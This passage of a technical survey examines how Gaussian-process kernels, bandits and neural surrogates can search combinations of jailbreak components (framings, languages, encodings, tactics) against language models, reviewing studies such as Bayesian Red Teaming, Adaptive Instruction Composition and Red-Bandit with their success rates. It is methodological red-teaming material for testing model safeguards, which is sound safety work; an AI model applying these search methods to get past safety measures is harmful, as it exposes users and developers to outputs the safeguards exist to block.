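The best pair consisted of an expert-written prompt and an encoding that disguises sensitive words. It succeeded on 83% of requests, while the expert prompt alone succeeded on 63% and the encoding alone on 40%. Zhou and colleagues call the best combinations synergistic. But a pair can beat both of its parts without any interaction, simply because two main effects add up. The contrast is

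$$0.83 - 0.63 - 0.40 + f_0 = f_0 - 0.20,$$

where f₀ is the success rate with no attack. It is positive only if f₀ is above 20%. Another of their results puts the encoding at 32%, which lowers this threshold to 12%.

Atil and colleagues measured a 13.5% attack success rate for plain English requests to the same model, on a somewhat different set of HarmBench requests. With that figure, an additive model predicts between 82% and 90% for the pair, depending on the rate for the encoding. The observed 83% is within this range, so the best combination in the study gives no clear evidence of an interaction. A search with the overlap kernel could have found that combination from tests of its parts.

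This evidence against interactions is weaker than it may seem, because it comes from only the ten most successful combinations. The memory might also contain pairs whose components cancel each other's effects, but those pairs would not be in the top ten.

The experiments on how the system chooses attacks are harder to interpret. On GPT-4o, the system succeeded on 69% of requests with its memory, 43% without it and 12% when it picked attacks at random. The memory records combinations separately, so it can capture interactions, but it also records how well each attack works alone, which could account for much of the gain.

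The 12% is surprising, since the encoding and the expert prompt each succeed on more than 35% of requests to GPT-4o when used alone. Random selection may have combined attacks that interfere with each other. It may also have picked mostly weak attacks, such as a few-shot method that succeeds on only 3% of requests alone. Distinguishing these explanations would require measuring the success rate of every attack in the library, alone and in pairs, on the same target.

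## Models that can represent interactions, and how to check for them

The overlap kernel rules out interactions because its covariance falls in a straight line as two configurations differ on more components. Let κ(d) be the covariance between two configurations that differ on d components. The four configurations in the contrast C form four pairs that differ on one component and two pairs that differ on both, so

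$$\mathrm{Var}(C) = 4\,\big[\kappa(0) - 2\kappa(1) + \kappa(2)\big].$$

With five components and σ² = 1, the overlap kernel gives 1, 0.8 and 0.6 for the three covariances, so the bracket is 0. If the covariance drops steeply at first and then levels off, the bracket is positive, and the model can learn from data that two components interact.

### Multiplying instead of adding

Multiplying one kernel per component produces such a curve. A product of plain indicators would give every combination its own model, but the product becomes useful if each factor equals some ρ > 0 when the categories differ. The correlation between two configurations that differ in d components is then ρ^d. With ρ = 0.5, it falls from 1 to 0.5 to 0.25 as d goes from 0 to 2, and the variance of C is 1.

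The kernel in Casmopolitan works this way. Wan and colleagues put the overlap kernel inside an exponential and give each component its own parameter ℓᵢ:

$$k_h(h,h') = \exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{c}\sum_{i=1}^{c}\ell_i\,\mathbb{1}[h_i=h_i']\Big).$$

Because the exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, a mismatch on component i multiplies the covariance by ρᵢ = exp(−ℓᵢ/c). In the running example, ℓᵢ = 3.47 gives ρᵢ = 0.5. Wan and colleagues call these parameters length scales, but a larger ℓᵢ makes the component matter more, the opposite of a length scale in a Gaussian kernel. Since each component has its own ℓᵢ, the model can learn that framing affects the score more than topic does, whereas the overlap kernel weights all components equally.

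Carpintero Perez and colleagues also mistakenly list this kernel as indefinite. Each factor is a constant plus a positive multiple of an indicator, so each factor is a valid kernel, and so is their product.

For mixed spaces, Casmopolitan uses the new k_h in CoCaBO's mixture of sum and product. When the numerical settings are fixed, the mixture is still a constant plus a multiple of k_h, so it allows categorical interactions for every λ. The product term also lets the interaction between a framing and a language change with temperature.

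Wan and colleagues compared the two categorical kernels on four problems, with between 25 and 200 variables. Their kernel generally did better than the overlap kernel, but it differs in two ways, since it allows interactions and also weights the components separately. Testing a weighted overlap kernel would have shown how much of the gain came from the weights alone.

### The graph kernel and the equivalence

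COMBO, a method for purely categorical problems that Oh and colleagues published in 2019, starts from a network. Every combination is a node, and an edge joins two combinations that differ on one component. In the running example the network has 32,768 nodes with 35 neighbours each. Imagine putting one unit of heat on a node and letting it spread along the edges for a time β. The covariance between two combinations is the amount of heat that has reached the second from the first. Formally,

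$$k_\beta(h,h') = \sum_j e^{-\beta\lambda_j}\,f_j(h)\,f_j(h'),$$

where λⱼ and fⱼ are the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of the network's Laplacian matrix (the number of neighbours of each node on the diagonal, minus the matrix of edges). This is called a heat kernel. COMBO lets β differ between components.

Doumont, Picheny and colleagues (2025), in *Omnipresent Yet Overlooked*, proved that the kernels of Casmopolitan and COMBO are the same up to a scale factor. The network is a product of one small network per component, in which every category is a neighbour of every other. The heat kernel therefore splits into one factor per component. For a component with g categories, the factor is

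$$\frac{1+(g-1)e^{-\beta g}}{g}\ \text{ if the categories match,}\qquad \frac{1-e^{-\beta g}}{g}\ \text{ if they differ.}$$

Dividing the second value by the first gives the ρ of that component. With eight categories, β ≈ 0.27 gives ρ = 0.5. Every positive β corresponds to exactly one positive ℓᵢ, so the two methods describe the same set of kernels with different parameters.

The link to one-hot encoding takes one more step. If two configurations differ on d components, their one-hot vectors differ in 2d places, and the squared distance between the vectors is 2d. A Gaussian kernel with a single length scale ℓ then gives

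$$\exp\!\Big(-\frac{2d}{2\ell^2}\Big) = \big(e^{-1/\ell^2}\big)^{d} = \rho^{\,d}.$$

If all components share one parameter, Casmopolitan's kernel is an ordinary Gaussian kernel on one-hot inputs. The same holds for COMBO with a single β if all components have the same number of categories, as they do in the running example.

The equivalence fails if the Gaussian kernel has a separate length scale for each of the 40 one-hot columns. The similarity between two different languages is then a product of one number for each language, which cannot represent two separate pairs of similar languages. A tester can weight framing and topic differently by using one length scale for all eight framing columns and another for all eight topic columns, which gives the Casmopolitan kernel again.

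The paper also derives the kernel from the most general one possible, which shows how much the kernel assumes. A free covariance for every pair of combinations in the running example would take about 537 million parameters. Assuming that the kernel is a product over components reduces this to 180, or 36 for each component. Also assuming that all pairs of different categories within a component are equally similar leaves six: one ρ per component and an overall variance. The first assumption still allows interactions of every order, but the second prevents the kernel from learning which languages resemble each other. A tester can drop the second assumption and multiply together richer kernels for the individual components, such as the grouped or latent-variable kernels.

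### What remains of the case against one-hot encoding

With one shared length scale, the kernel that Wan and colleagues proposed in 2021 as an alternative to one-hot encoding is identical to the one-hot kernel. One-hot encoding turns seven inputs into 42. Ru and colleagues objected to this expansion when they presented their own kernel in 2020, and Wan and colleagues wrote that the extra columns aggravate the curse of dimensionality. The extra columns do no harm when the length scale is shared, because the covariance then depends only on the number of mismatches.

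The objection to *searching* the one-hot space as if it were continuous still stands, but it concerns the optimiser and not the kernel.

The equivalence also means that the comparison between CoCaBO and one-hot encoding mostly tested whether modelling categorical interactions helps. CoCaBO's kernel was made for categories but leaves those interactions out, while the makeshift one-hot kernel includes them.

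Target encoding, one of the encodings Ngo and colleagues use, can also hide interactions, though less obviously. It replaces each category with a number such as its average score. The model then treats two languages with the same average as nearly identical, even if one works only with framing a and the other only with framing a′.

### Experiments with everything else fixed

To check whether the equivalence holds in practice, Doumont and colleagues changed only the kernel, keeping the same genetic algorithm, trust region and expected improvement. Each run had 20 initial tests and up to 200 iterations, with one test at a time. They ran nearly every method with at least 20 random seeds.

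The comparison covered seven kernels, the four equivalent ones and three relatives in which the covariance falls with the number of mismatches along a different curve. All seven performed almost identically on every problem. This is not very surprising, because a kernel that depends only on the number of mismatches among five components is defined by just six numbers, κ(0) to κ(5). A tester therefore gains little from choosing carefully among these curves.

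The additive kernels (the overlap kernel and one that sums over random groups of components) often did worse on the standard benchmarks, but they did better than the kernels with all interactions on two biological problems, antibody design and RNA folding. Doumont and colleagues point to evidence from related biological tasks that single effects and pairwise interactions already predict well. The ranking also depended on the search method. On the same two problems, CoCaBO's kernel did better than Casmopolitan's when both used the same optimiser, but the complete Casmopolitan method beat the complete CoCaBO method.

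Two other kernels, used in the methods BODi and BOSS, owe part of their reputation to several standard benchmark problems whose best solution has a special structure, such as the same category repeated many times. When Doumont and colleagues relabelled the categories to move the optimum to a random place, both kernels did much worse on several problems. The heat kernels were unaffected because they use only matches and mismatches between categories. This matters for red-teaming, where the numbering of framings or languages is arbitrary.

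The methods differed much more in speed than in accuracy. Not counting the time for the tests themselves, a run of the original COMBO took 6,163 seconds on a pest-control problem with 25 variables, compared with 404 for the one-hot version and 227 for CoCaBO. The experiments included no numerical settings.

### The two-by-two example again

The overlap kernel was certain that the pair (a, b) would score 0.05, when it actually scored 0.60. Now replace it with a product kernel with ρ = 0.5 for both components. The tester has again measured the other three combinations exactly, at 0.05 each, and the prior mean is 0 and the prior variance 1. The prediction for the fourth is

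$$\rho f(a,b') + \rho f(a',b) - \rho^2 f(a',b') = 0.025 + 0.025 - 0.0125 \approx 0.04,$$

with variance (1 − ρ²)² = 0.56. Repeating the three tests cannot bring the variance below this value. Even if the tester measured all 63 other combinations of eight framings and eight languages, the variance at (a, b) would still be 0.32.

The table gives the upper confidence bounds with a noise variance of 0.1 and β = 2.

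| Untested combinations | Number | Variance, product kernel | Bound, product kernel | Bound, overlap kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New framing and new language | 36 | 0.90 | 1.92 | 2.00 |
| a with a new language, or b with a new framing | 12 | 0.75 | 1.76 | 1.69 |
| a′ with a new language, or b′ with a new framing | 12 | 0.69 | 1.69 | 1.65 |
| a with b | 1 | 0.61 | 1.60 | 0.99 |

The successful pair still ranks last of 61. With the product kernel, the prediction for this pair is uncertain enough that it will eventually be chosen, but the tester has no reason to try it soon. The prediction stays near 0.04 until the tester runs the pair, because the kernel allows for interactions but cannot predict them in advance. For Claude Sonnet 4 and Turkish, where the three known rates were 6%, 5% and 0%, the same formula predicts 1%, whereas Atil and colleagues observed 44%.

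The product kernel's advantage appears once the successful pair has been tested and scored 0.60. If there is no noise, the kernel reproduces that score exactly, whereas the closest additive fit was 0.46. It also raises its predictions to 0.22 for the 12 combinations that join a or b with a new value of the other component. The search then explores near the successful pair, but the model does not predict that a or b works everywhere. The product kernel also helps when choosing batches, because pending tests of (a, b′) and (a′, b) no longer reduce the variance at (a, b) to 0.

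Estimating ρ can make the model falsely certain again. If nearly every early test scores about the same, maximum likelihood favours a ρ close to 1, because similar scores are more probable when they are strongly correlated. With ρ = 0.9, the variance at (a, b) is only 0.04. Red-teaming searches are especially prone to this problem because they often begin with a long run of refusals. A prior that keeps ρ away from 1 would help, and so should averaging over many plausible parameter values, as COMBO does, instead of using the single best fit.

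### Models limited to pairs

Between no interactions and all of them lies a model with main effects and pairs. Baptista and Poloczek (2018), in *Bayesian Optimization of Combinatorial Structures*, use one in their method BOCS. For binary variables x₁, …, x_d the model is

$$f(x) = \alpha_0 + \sum_j \alpha_j x_j + \sum_{i<j}\alpha_{ij}x_i x_j.$$

The model is a linear regression with an extra column for every pair of variables. They note that higher-order terms make it more expressive but less accurate when data are limited, and found that stopping at pairs was an excellent compromise.

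The number of coefficients in BOCS's quadratic model grows with the square of the number of variables, so BOCS gives them a sparse prior called the horseshoe. One shared parameter pulls all coefficients towards 0, and a second parameter for each coefficient, with a heavy-tailed distribution, lets a few of them stay large. BOCS then uses Thompson sampling, which draws a set of coefficients from the posterior and maximises the resulting quadratic function. Finding the exact maximum is hard in general, so BOCS uses an approximation or simulated annealing.

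The random draw was essential. When Baptista and Poloczek used the best-fitting coefficients instead, the search stopped improving early. On a problem where lower values are better, it ended at 1.19, while the best version of BOCS reached 0.11.

On random quadratic functions of ten variables, which have the form that BOCS assumes, BOCS came within about 0.01 of the optimum after 100 iterations, compared with 0.25 for a Gaussian process with expected improvement. On an aircraft design problem, where nothing guarantees that form, simulated annealing, which uses no model, did best. *Scalable Combinatorial Bayesian Optimization with Tractable Statistical models* (2020) similarly reports that BOCS does well when its assumption of low-order interactions holds, and that COMBO does better when higher-order interactions matter. BOCS can also be slow. Wan and colleagues left it out of a problem with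 60 binary variables because one run took more than 100 hours.

A Gaussian process can have the same limit on its order. Doumont and colleagues adapt an older kernel for numerical inputs that adds up products over all single components, all pairs, and so on, with a separate weight for each order. If each factor is an indicator and two configurations agree on m components, the kernel becomes

$$k(h,h') = \sigma_1\, m + \sigma_2\,\frac{m(m-1)}{2} + \sigma_3\,\frac{m(m-1)(m-2)}{6} + \dots$$

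Each term counts the groups of that size on which the two configurations agree. Setting every weight except σ₁ to 0 gives the overlap kernel. Keeping σ₁ and σ₂ gives a model with main effects and pairwise interactions. If all the weights are equal and the kernel also includes a constant of the same size, it equals 2^m, which is the product kernel with ρ = 0.5. The table shows the correlations for five components, with σ₁ = σ₂ in the middle column.

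| Components that differ | Overlap | Main effects and pairs | Product, ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.03 |

The estimated weights also show how much of the variation each order of interaction explains, so a tester could use them to check whether pairwise interactions matter. Doumont and colleagues describe this kernel but did not test it.

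Five components with eight values each have 5 × 7 = 35 main effects. The ten pairs of components have 7 × 7 = 49 interaction terms each, or 490 in total. Triples add 3,430 terms, groups of four add 12,005, and the full combination adds 16,807. With the overall average, that makes 32,768 terms, the same as the number of combinations. A model that stops at pairs has 1 + 35 + 490 = 526 unknowns, slightly more than the 500 tests, so it depends on its prior.

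A sparse prior is a good choice if few pairs of values interact. The results of Atil and colleagues suggest that many do, since 48 of their 108 contrasts between attack method and language were at least 20 points. The interactions might still be limited to a few pairs of components, with method and language interacting strongly while topic and output format add their effects independently. A prior that shrinks all 49 terms of a component pair together would fit this pattern better than one that treats each term separately.

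A pairwise model can also help with a failure that needs three components. Suppose the target fails only when one framing, one language and one output format are combined. With complete data, a main-effects model would predict 0.04 for the failing combination, and a pairwise model would predict 0.33. The true value is 1, but the pairwise model's next-highest prediction is only 0.10, so the failing combination still stands out.

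### The case for main effects only

A model that can represent interactions has to estimate more unknowns from the same data. For framing and language alone, a main-effects model has 15 unknowns and a full table has 64. In a least-squares fit to n tests with noise variance τ², the average squared error due to noise is τ² times the number of unknowns, divided by n. With yes-or-no scores, a failure rate of 0.3 and 500 tests, the standard error of a prediction is about 8 percentage points for main effects and 16 for the full table. The full table predicts better only if the typical interaction term exceeds 14 points, which corresponds to contrasts of about 33 points. A tester may therefore predict better by ignoring real interactions of moderate size.

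A Gaussian process eases this trade-off because its prior shrinks the interactions by an amount that depends on ρ. With ρ = 0.5 and eight categories, main effects account for 23% of the prior variation between configurations, pairs for 36%, and higher orders for 41%. A model with this prior attributes much of the variation in its data to specific combinations, so it generalises slowly. With ρ = 0.9, main effects account for 83%, and the model behaves almost like an additive one.

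The strongest evidence for simple models comes from Doumont and colleagues (October 2026), who found that the overlap kernel with a better optimiser came close to one-hot encoding on five categorical problems. The number of unknowns may explain this. The largest problem has 125 binary variables, which gives 125 main effects and 7,750 pairs, and the budget was 200 tests, too few for any model to estimate that many pairs. The running example has 35 main effects, 490 pairs and 500 tests, so there is more to gain from modelling interactions.

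The trust region probably helped as well. A main-effects model can exactly fit the scores of the 35 neighbours that differ from any given configuration in one component, whatever the interactions. A search that changes one or two components of its best result at a time can therefore do well even if the model is wrong elsewhere. It still needs a first success, and if two components work only together, there may be no single change that improves the score.

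These benchmarks omit mixed spaces and batches, where the overlap kernel's false certainty causes additional problems. They are also deterministic, while red-teaming scores are noisy. Noise favours the simple model because it makes interactions harder to estimate, so the lack of noise in these benchmarks puts that model at a disadvantage.

### Checks a tester can run

**Held-out predictions.** The tester fits a model with an additive kernel and a model with an interacting kernel to the same tests, then compares the probability each assigns to the scores of held-out tests. If the interacting kernel does clearly better, interactions are common enough to matter. The held-out tests should be chosen at random, because tests chosen by the search cluster around its best results.

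Noise limits what this comparison can show. On the relative error measure used by Carpintero Perez and colleagues, always predicting the mean scores 1, and without noise a perfect model scores 0. With yes-or-no scores, an average failure rate of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.2 in the true rates, even a perfect model would score 0.90. We should therefore expect small differences between kernels, and a single split of the data can easily reverse them. A red-teamer cannot realistically collect the 50 independent training samples used in that study. Repeatedly splitting the same data needs no new data but is a weaker check.

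The comparison also misses rare interactions. In the two-by-two example, only one or two of 100 random tests contain the pair (a, b). Even if the interacting model predicted the pair's true rate of 0.60 and the additive model predicted 0.05, the expected difference in log-likelihood would be about 1.8, which chance differences on the other 98 tests can outweigh. If the data used to fit the models don't contain the pair, there is no difference.

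The most direct check is a replicated two-by-two contrast, which needs no Gaussian process. The tester picks two components, runs all four combinations several times each, and computes the contrast C. In the example, 20 repeats of each combination give a standard error of 0.14, so the contrast of 0.55 is about four standard errors from 0. With ten repeats, it would be 2.8 standard errors from 0.

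But this check covers very little. Repeating one contrast 20 times takes 80 tests, and there are 490 possible contrasts when one ordinary value of each component is the reference. The other components also stay fixed, so a contrast that is 0 for one topic could be large for another.

A contrast also depends on the scale. Suppose the base rate is 10% and each of two components raises it to 30%. If their effects add up on the log-odds scale, the two together give 62%, so C is 12 points on the probability scale even though there is no interaction on the log-odds scale. The judge can also create a contrast. If it misses half of the failures in one language, every framing will seem to have half its true effect in that language.

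**Designs that cover every pair.** Instead of starting with random tests, the tester can arrange them so that every pair of values from two different components occurs at least once. Eight values for each of two components make 64 pairs, so the design needs at least 64 tests. For five components, 64 are enough. Number the tests by two coordinates u and v with eight values each, and set the five components to

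$$u,\quad v,\quad u+v,\quad u+sv,\quad u+tv,$$

where the arithmetic is that of the finite field with eight elements, and s and t are two different elements other than 0 and 1. The values of any two components then determine u and v, so each pair of values occurs in exactly one test. By comparison, 64 random tests would leave about 234 of the 640 pairs untested.

The design also shows each component value exactly eight times, which helps with estimating main effects. But it tries each pair only once, so a pair that fails 60% of the time goes unnoticed with probability 40%. Running the design three times, with the numerical settings varied between runs, would reduce this to about 6% if the settings make little difference, but would take 192 tests. Each test contains ten pairs, so a failure doesn't identify its cause, and the tester has to follow up by changing one component at a time.

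The 64 tests leave out most combinations of three values, since any particular triple has a one-in-eight chance of being included. A similar design that covers every triple needs 512 tests, just over the whole budget.

The tester can choose some tests at random throughout the search, say 45 of the 450 that follow the initial ones. Every combination then has some chance of being tested, however low its predicted score and variance. The random tests also supply the held-out data for comparing kernels, and they can show that a model is wrong in general, for example if it predicts an average failure rate of 5% and 12 of the 45 random tests fail.

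Random tests are a poor way to find one particular interaction. The chance that at least one of 45 random tests includes a given pair of values is 51%. If the target fails in 60% of tests that include the pair, the chance of seeing at least one such failure is 35%. The chance that at least one of the 45 tests includes a given triple is 8%.

All of these checks use calls that could go to the search. One covering design, 45 random tests and one contrast with 20 repeats take 189 of the 500 calls, leaving 311. The search effectively loses fewer than 189 calls, because the covering design replaces the 50 random tests at the start and the Gaussian process can learn from all of the results.

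## What has been found on language models

No published study appears to have used a mixed categorical and continuous Gaussian process to search attack configurations for a language model. The case for doing so comes from related work: mixed kernels used to attack other kinds of model, Gaussian processes that search over the text of an attack instead of its components, and other learning methods that search over combinations of components.

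The closest use of a mixed kernel is an attack on an image classifier. Wan and colleagues used Casmopolitan to look for small changes to an image that make the classifier choose a particular wrong label. Each attack had 43 categorical variables (42 pixel positions and a method of enlarging the pattern) and 42 numerical ones (how much to change each pixel). The search could make at most 250 queries, half as many as in the running example, with twelve times as many variables. But the classifier returns a score for every label, so each query shows how close the image is to success, whereas a language model's refusal gives no such measure unless the judge grades it.

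### Searching over text

Most work on language models converts text into embeddings and searches over those. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, and texts with similar meanings usually get similar numbers. *Black Box Adversarial Prompting for Foundation Models* (2023) describes the basic loop, in which a program proposes a point in the space of word embeddings, converts it to real words, sends them to the target model and uses the result to propose the next point. Basani's *GASP* applies Bayesian optimisation in a continuous embedding space.

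More recently, Miao, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Chatter Attack*, searched for text that makes reasoning models write needlessly long answers, using a Matérn kernel on embeddings and the upper confidence bound. Their search multiplied the average answer length by up to 18.5, compared with 31.5 for a version that used the target's gradients. However, they computed the score from the probabilities the target assigns to particular words. These contain far more information than a yes-or-no judgement, and are unavailable to a tester who sees only the target's text.

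None of these methods has separate variables for framing, language or topic.

### Bayesian Red Teaming

Bayesian Red Teaming (Lee et al., 2023) remains the most direct test of a Gaussian process as a red-teaming tool. It starts from a pool of texts from dialogue datasets or a language model. A Gaussian process with a Matérn kernel predicts the judge's score for each text from its embedding.

With a kernel on sentence embeddings, one text can inform the prediction for another even if they share no category. The kernel also doesn't assume that the effects of topic and framing are additive, so it avoids the false certainty of the overlap kernel. But a sentence embedding mixes a text's features together, so a developer can't tell from the fitted model whether the topic or the framing caused a failure.

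Lee and colleagues base their penalty for resembling earlier failures on a measure of variety called Self-BLEU. BLEU measures how many of a text's words and short word sequences also occur in a set of reference texts. Self-BLEU compares each text in a set with all the others and takes the average, so a low value means a varied set. To compare sets of different sizes, they average Self-BLEU over random subsets of k texts, with k = 100 in the experiments. The search looks for the text u that maximises

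$$R(u) - \lambda\,\text{Self-BLEU}^{(k)}\big(\{u\}\cup T^+\big),$$

where R(u) is the judged score of the target's response, T⁺ is the set of failures found so far, and λ is the weight on variety.

The Gaussian process only has to model R, because the program can compute the Self-BLEU term exactly without calling the target. The term lowers the predicted mean by a known amount and leaves the variance unchanged, so expected improvement works as usual.

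The right value of λ depends on how many failures the search has found. After 1,000 failures, a new text is about a thousandth of the set. The Self-BLEU term, on a scale from 0 to 1, then differs by less than about 0.001 between an original text and a near-copy. λ would therefore have to be at least 100 to outweigh a difference of 0.1 in predicted score. Lee and colleagues adjust λ during the search according to how varied the failures are.

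Self-BLEU measures variety of wording, not variety of weaknesses. In these experiments it counted single words and pairs of adjacent words. If one framing makes the target fail on every topic, the failures will be worded differently for each topic and look varied, even though a developer has only one problem to fix.

The penalty covers only failures from earlier rounds, so a determinantal point process keeps the texts within a batch different from one another. To save computation, the program fits the Gaussian process to a subset of the data chosen by farthest point clustering, which favours points far from those already in the subset. Fitting to 1,000 results takes about 8,000 times less computation than fitting to 20,000.

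**Editing.** A second version of the method can also replace words, with suggestions from a language model that fills in blanks. This makes the search space much larger. A sentence of 15 words with 40 possible replacements for each has 600 versions with one change and 168,000 with two. Scoring every version of every text in the pool would take too long, so the method uses two Gaussian processes:

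- The selector predicts how high a text could score after the best edit. It learns from pairs of an original text and the score of its edited version.
- The editor predicts the score of an edited text directly, and the program uses it to choose among the edits of the text that the selector picked.

Lee and colleagues also tried giving the selector a classifier's rating of how offensive the text itself is as an extra input. Computing this rating requires no call to the target. Its correlation with the target's judged score was between 0.24 and 0.46 on the four pools for which they report it.

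The main target was BlenderBot-3B, an open chatbot. The table shows the percentage of 20,000 queries that produced an offensive response. Language models wrote the queries in the Bloom and OPT pools, and the other three pools come from dialogue datasets. The last of these, Bot Adversarial Dialogue, contains conversations in which people tried to provoke chatbots.

| Pool | Texts in pool | Random | Most offensive texts first | Selection | Selection with offensiveness rating | Editing |
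|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloom | 1 million | 0.8 | 7.8 | 10.3 | 12.4 | 39.1 |
| OPT-66B | 500,000 | 4.2 | 41.5 | 11.4 | 52.5 | 70.8 |
| ConvAI2 | 116,000 | 1.1 | 4.8 | 4.3 | 4.8 | 44.0 |
| Empathetic Dialogues | 63,000 | 2.8 | 6.5 | 7.0 | 7.2 | 41.3 |
| Bot Adversarial Dialogue | 63,000 | 25.2 | 57.2 | 50.2 | 57.5 | 65.2 |

On the Bloom pool, random testing found about 160 failures, selection about 2,060 and editing about 7,820. Editing also found more varied failures than random testing on every pool, as measured by Self-BLEU.

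Sending the most offensive texts first, without learning anything from the target, beat the plain Gaussian process on three of the five pools, including by 30 percentage points on the OPT pool. With the offensiveness rating as an extra input, the Gaussian process matched or beat this ranking on all five pools, but on three of them the difference was less than one point. A red-teamer should therefore compare an adaptive search with a sensible ranking as well as with random tests.

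The gains from selection were small on two of those pools because the pools contain few texts that cause a failure. At the random failure rate of 2.8%, Empathetic Dialogues contains about 1,760 such texts, so no selection method could exceed 8.8% over 20,000 queries. Selection reached 7.0%, finding about four-fifths of the failures in the pool. For ConvAI2 the ceiling is 6.4%, and selection found about two-thirds of the failures. A better kernel would therefore have helped very little on either pool. Editing reached more than 40% on both because it could produce texts outside the pool.

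Lee and colleagues then removed every text that the classifier rated as offensive, leaving only inputs that looked harmless. On the Bloom pool, random testing found failures in 0.6% of queries, selection in 6.4% and editing in 15.6%. Selection and editing both used the offensiveness rating as an input. They also tested two chatbots based on GPT-3.5, with 5,000 queries each. Selection raised the failure rate from 35.5% to 76.3% on one and from 10.7% to 40.4% on the other.

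These targets were weak by today's standards. One of the GPT-3.5 chatbots failed on more than a third of random inputs, and a failure meant only that a classifier labelled the response offensive. A Gaussian process learns little from a target that refuses everything. Even with a failure rate of 0.8%, the running example's 500 tests would produce only about four failures if chosen at random.

### Combinations of queries and tactics

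Adaptive Instruction Composition, the method of Zymet and colleagues, is closer to the running example because each test combines separate components. The program picks a harmful query from a set of 50,500 and a tactic from a set of 13,311. An attacker model writes a message from them, the target responds, and a judge model scores the result. The main experiments used one tactic per test, which gives 672 million combinations.

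A small neural network replaces the Gaussian process. The program converts the query and the tactic into embeddings, reduces each to ten numbers and joins the two lists, so the network has 20 inputs. It has one layer of 100 hidden units and 2,201 weights. The network gives a predicted score and a variance for each of 500 random candidates. The program chooses among the candidates by Thompson sampling, with a separate draw for each.

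The variance comes from the gradient g(x) of the network's output with respect to its weights:

$$s^2(x) = \lambda\, g(x)^{\top} U^{-1} g(x).$$

The matrix U starts as λ times the identity matrix, and each test adds g(x)g(x)ᵀ to it. The program keeps only the diagonal of U, so each weight contributes separately to the variance. A weight with gradient 1 contributes 1 before any test has affected it, whatever λ is, and λ/(λ + 1) after one test, which is 0.5 if λ = 1 and about 0.01 if λ = 0.01. With a small λ, the variance therefore becomes small after very few tests. The exploring setting used λ = 1, and the exploiting setting used 0.01 for the two Llama models and 0.1 for Mistral.

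The network can learn interactions between the query and the tactic because each hidden unit computes a weighted sum of all 20 inputs from the two joined embeddings and replaces negative results with 0. A linear model of the same inputs would just add an effect of the query to an effect of the tactic.

Suppose s is 1 for one group of related queries and 0 for the rest, and t is 1 for one group of related tactics and 0 for the rest. A hidden unit that computes max(0, s + t − 1) gives 1 when both are 1 and 0 otherwise. The interaction contrast is then 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. Without the max, the four values would be 1, 0, 0 and −1, and the contrast would be 0.

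The variance is also better than under the overlap kernel, where it would have fallen to zero for the fourth combination after tests of the other three. Here those tests leave this unit at 0, so they add nothing to U for its weights, and the prediction for the fourth combination remains uncertain.

This shows what the network can represent, but Zymet and colleagues did not test whether it learned interactions. Their ablations (experiments that change one part of the method at a time) do not include a model that only adds the effects of query and tactic.

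**Results.** Each run had 10,000 trials, and the table shows the percentage that the judge scored as failures.

| Target | Random | Exploring | Exploiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 25.2 | 36.3 | 56.7 |
| Llama-3-70B | 8.8 | 15.5 | 45.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.3 | 24.7 | 55.8 |

The higher rates came with less variety. For Llama-3-70B, the successful attacks break down as follows:

| | Random | Exploring | Exploiting |
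|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 876 | 1,552 | 4,500 |
| Different queries among them | 864 | 1,321 | 1,052 |
| Different tactics among them | 876 | 1,414 | 2,933 |
| Average similarity between attacks | 0.262 | 0.265 | 0.352 |

The exploiting search had almost three times as many successes as the exploring one, but its successes covered 20% fewer queries. It used each successful query about four times on average. On Mistral, the average similarity between the exploiting search's successful attacks rose from 0.26 early in the run to 0.42 at the end, but hardly changed for the exploring search. A developer who wants to know which requests the target will answer would learn more from the exploring search.

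The exploiting search narrowed its queries much more than its tactics. Zymet and colleagues infer that the targets' safeguards cover particular kinds of query but not necessarily particular kinds of tactic. If so, the search may have gained much of its advantage by finding topics that the target answers readily. Its successes did lean towards medical and health themes. Such an advantage would be a main effect of the query, which an additive model could also learn.

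**Transfer.** Zymet and colleagues trained the network on one target and then ran it on another for 5,000 trials without further training. After training on Mistral, the exploiting network succeeded in 25.4% of trials on Llama-3-70B, compared with 8.8% for random combinations and 45.0% for a network trained on Llama-3-70B. After training on Llama-3-70B, it succeeded in 55.5% of trials on Mistral, almost the same as the 56.7% for the network trained on Mistral. The comparison slightly favours the transferred networks, because the averages for the networks trained on the target include early trials, before they had learned much. Transfer still seems useful. A tester could learn on a cheap target and use the results as a starting point on an expensive one. A Gaussian process could use such results through its mean function.

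Another ablation replaced the standard Sentence-BERT embeddings with embeddings from the original BERT model, which lacks Sentence-BERT's training to place texts with similar meanings close together. The network then learned more slowly and reached a lower success rate. Representing each text with ten numbers also worked better than using 50. It made little difference whether the program scored 500 or 1,500 candidates, or whether it used Thompson sampling or an upper confidence bound.

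So the measure of similarity mattered more than the acquisition function, which agrees with the results for kernels. This finding also suggests a kernel for components with many values. With 200 topics, the tester could embed short topic descriptions and use a Gaussian kernel on the embeddings instead of an indicator. The target may still respond differently to topics with similar meanings, a risk that also arose with language families.

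These results apply only to a limited extent to the running example, whose budget of 500 tests is a twentieth of the 10,000 trials in one run. The success rates are measured over the full run, so they don't show how quickly the method learns.

### A bandit over attack styles

*Red-Bandit* (Ziakas, Loo and colleagues, 2025) uses a much simpler search over one variable, the attack style, which has ten values such as slang, role play and historical scenarios. It trains a separate version of an attacker model for each style. A bandit algorithm then chooses which version to use, based on a judge's verdicts on the target's earlier responses. The paper compares two such algorithms, UCB, which adds a bonus for styles it has rarely tried, and ε-greedy, which uses the best style so far 90% of the time and a random one otherwise.

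On GPT-4o, UCB succeeded on 29.8% of harmful requests with one attempt and on 93.3% with ten. Atoxia, the best earlier method in the comparison, reached 48.2% with one attempt and 82.4% with ten. The measure of success was generous, since any response without a typical refusal phrase counted. The rise from one attempt to ten is not evidence of learning, because ten independent attempts with a 29.8% chance each would succeed at least once 97% of the time.

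An ablation on Llama 3.1 8B separates the bandit's effect from that of the trained attackers. The table shows success with one attempt.

| | Random style | Bandit |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained attacker | 38.5% | 50.9% |
| Trained attackers | 55.8% | 58.7% |

The bandit added about 12 percentage points with an untrained attacker but only 3 with the trained attackers. The test set has 104 requests, so a 3-point gain is about three requests and could easily be due to chance.

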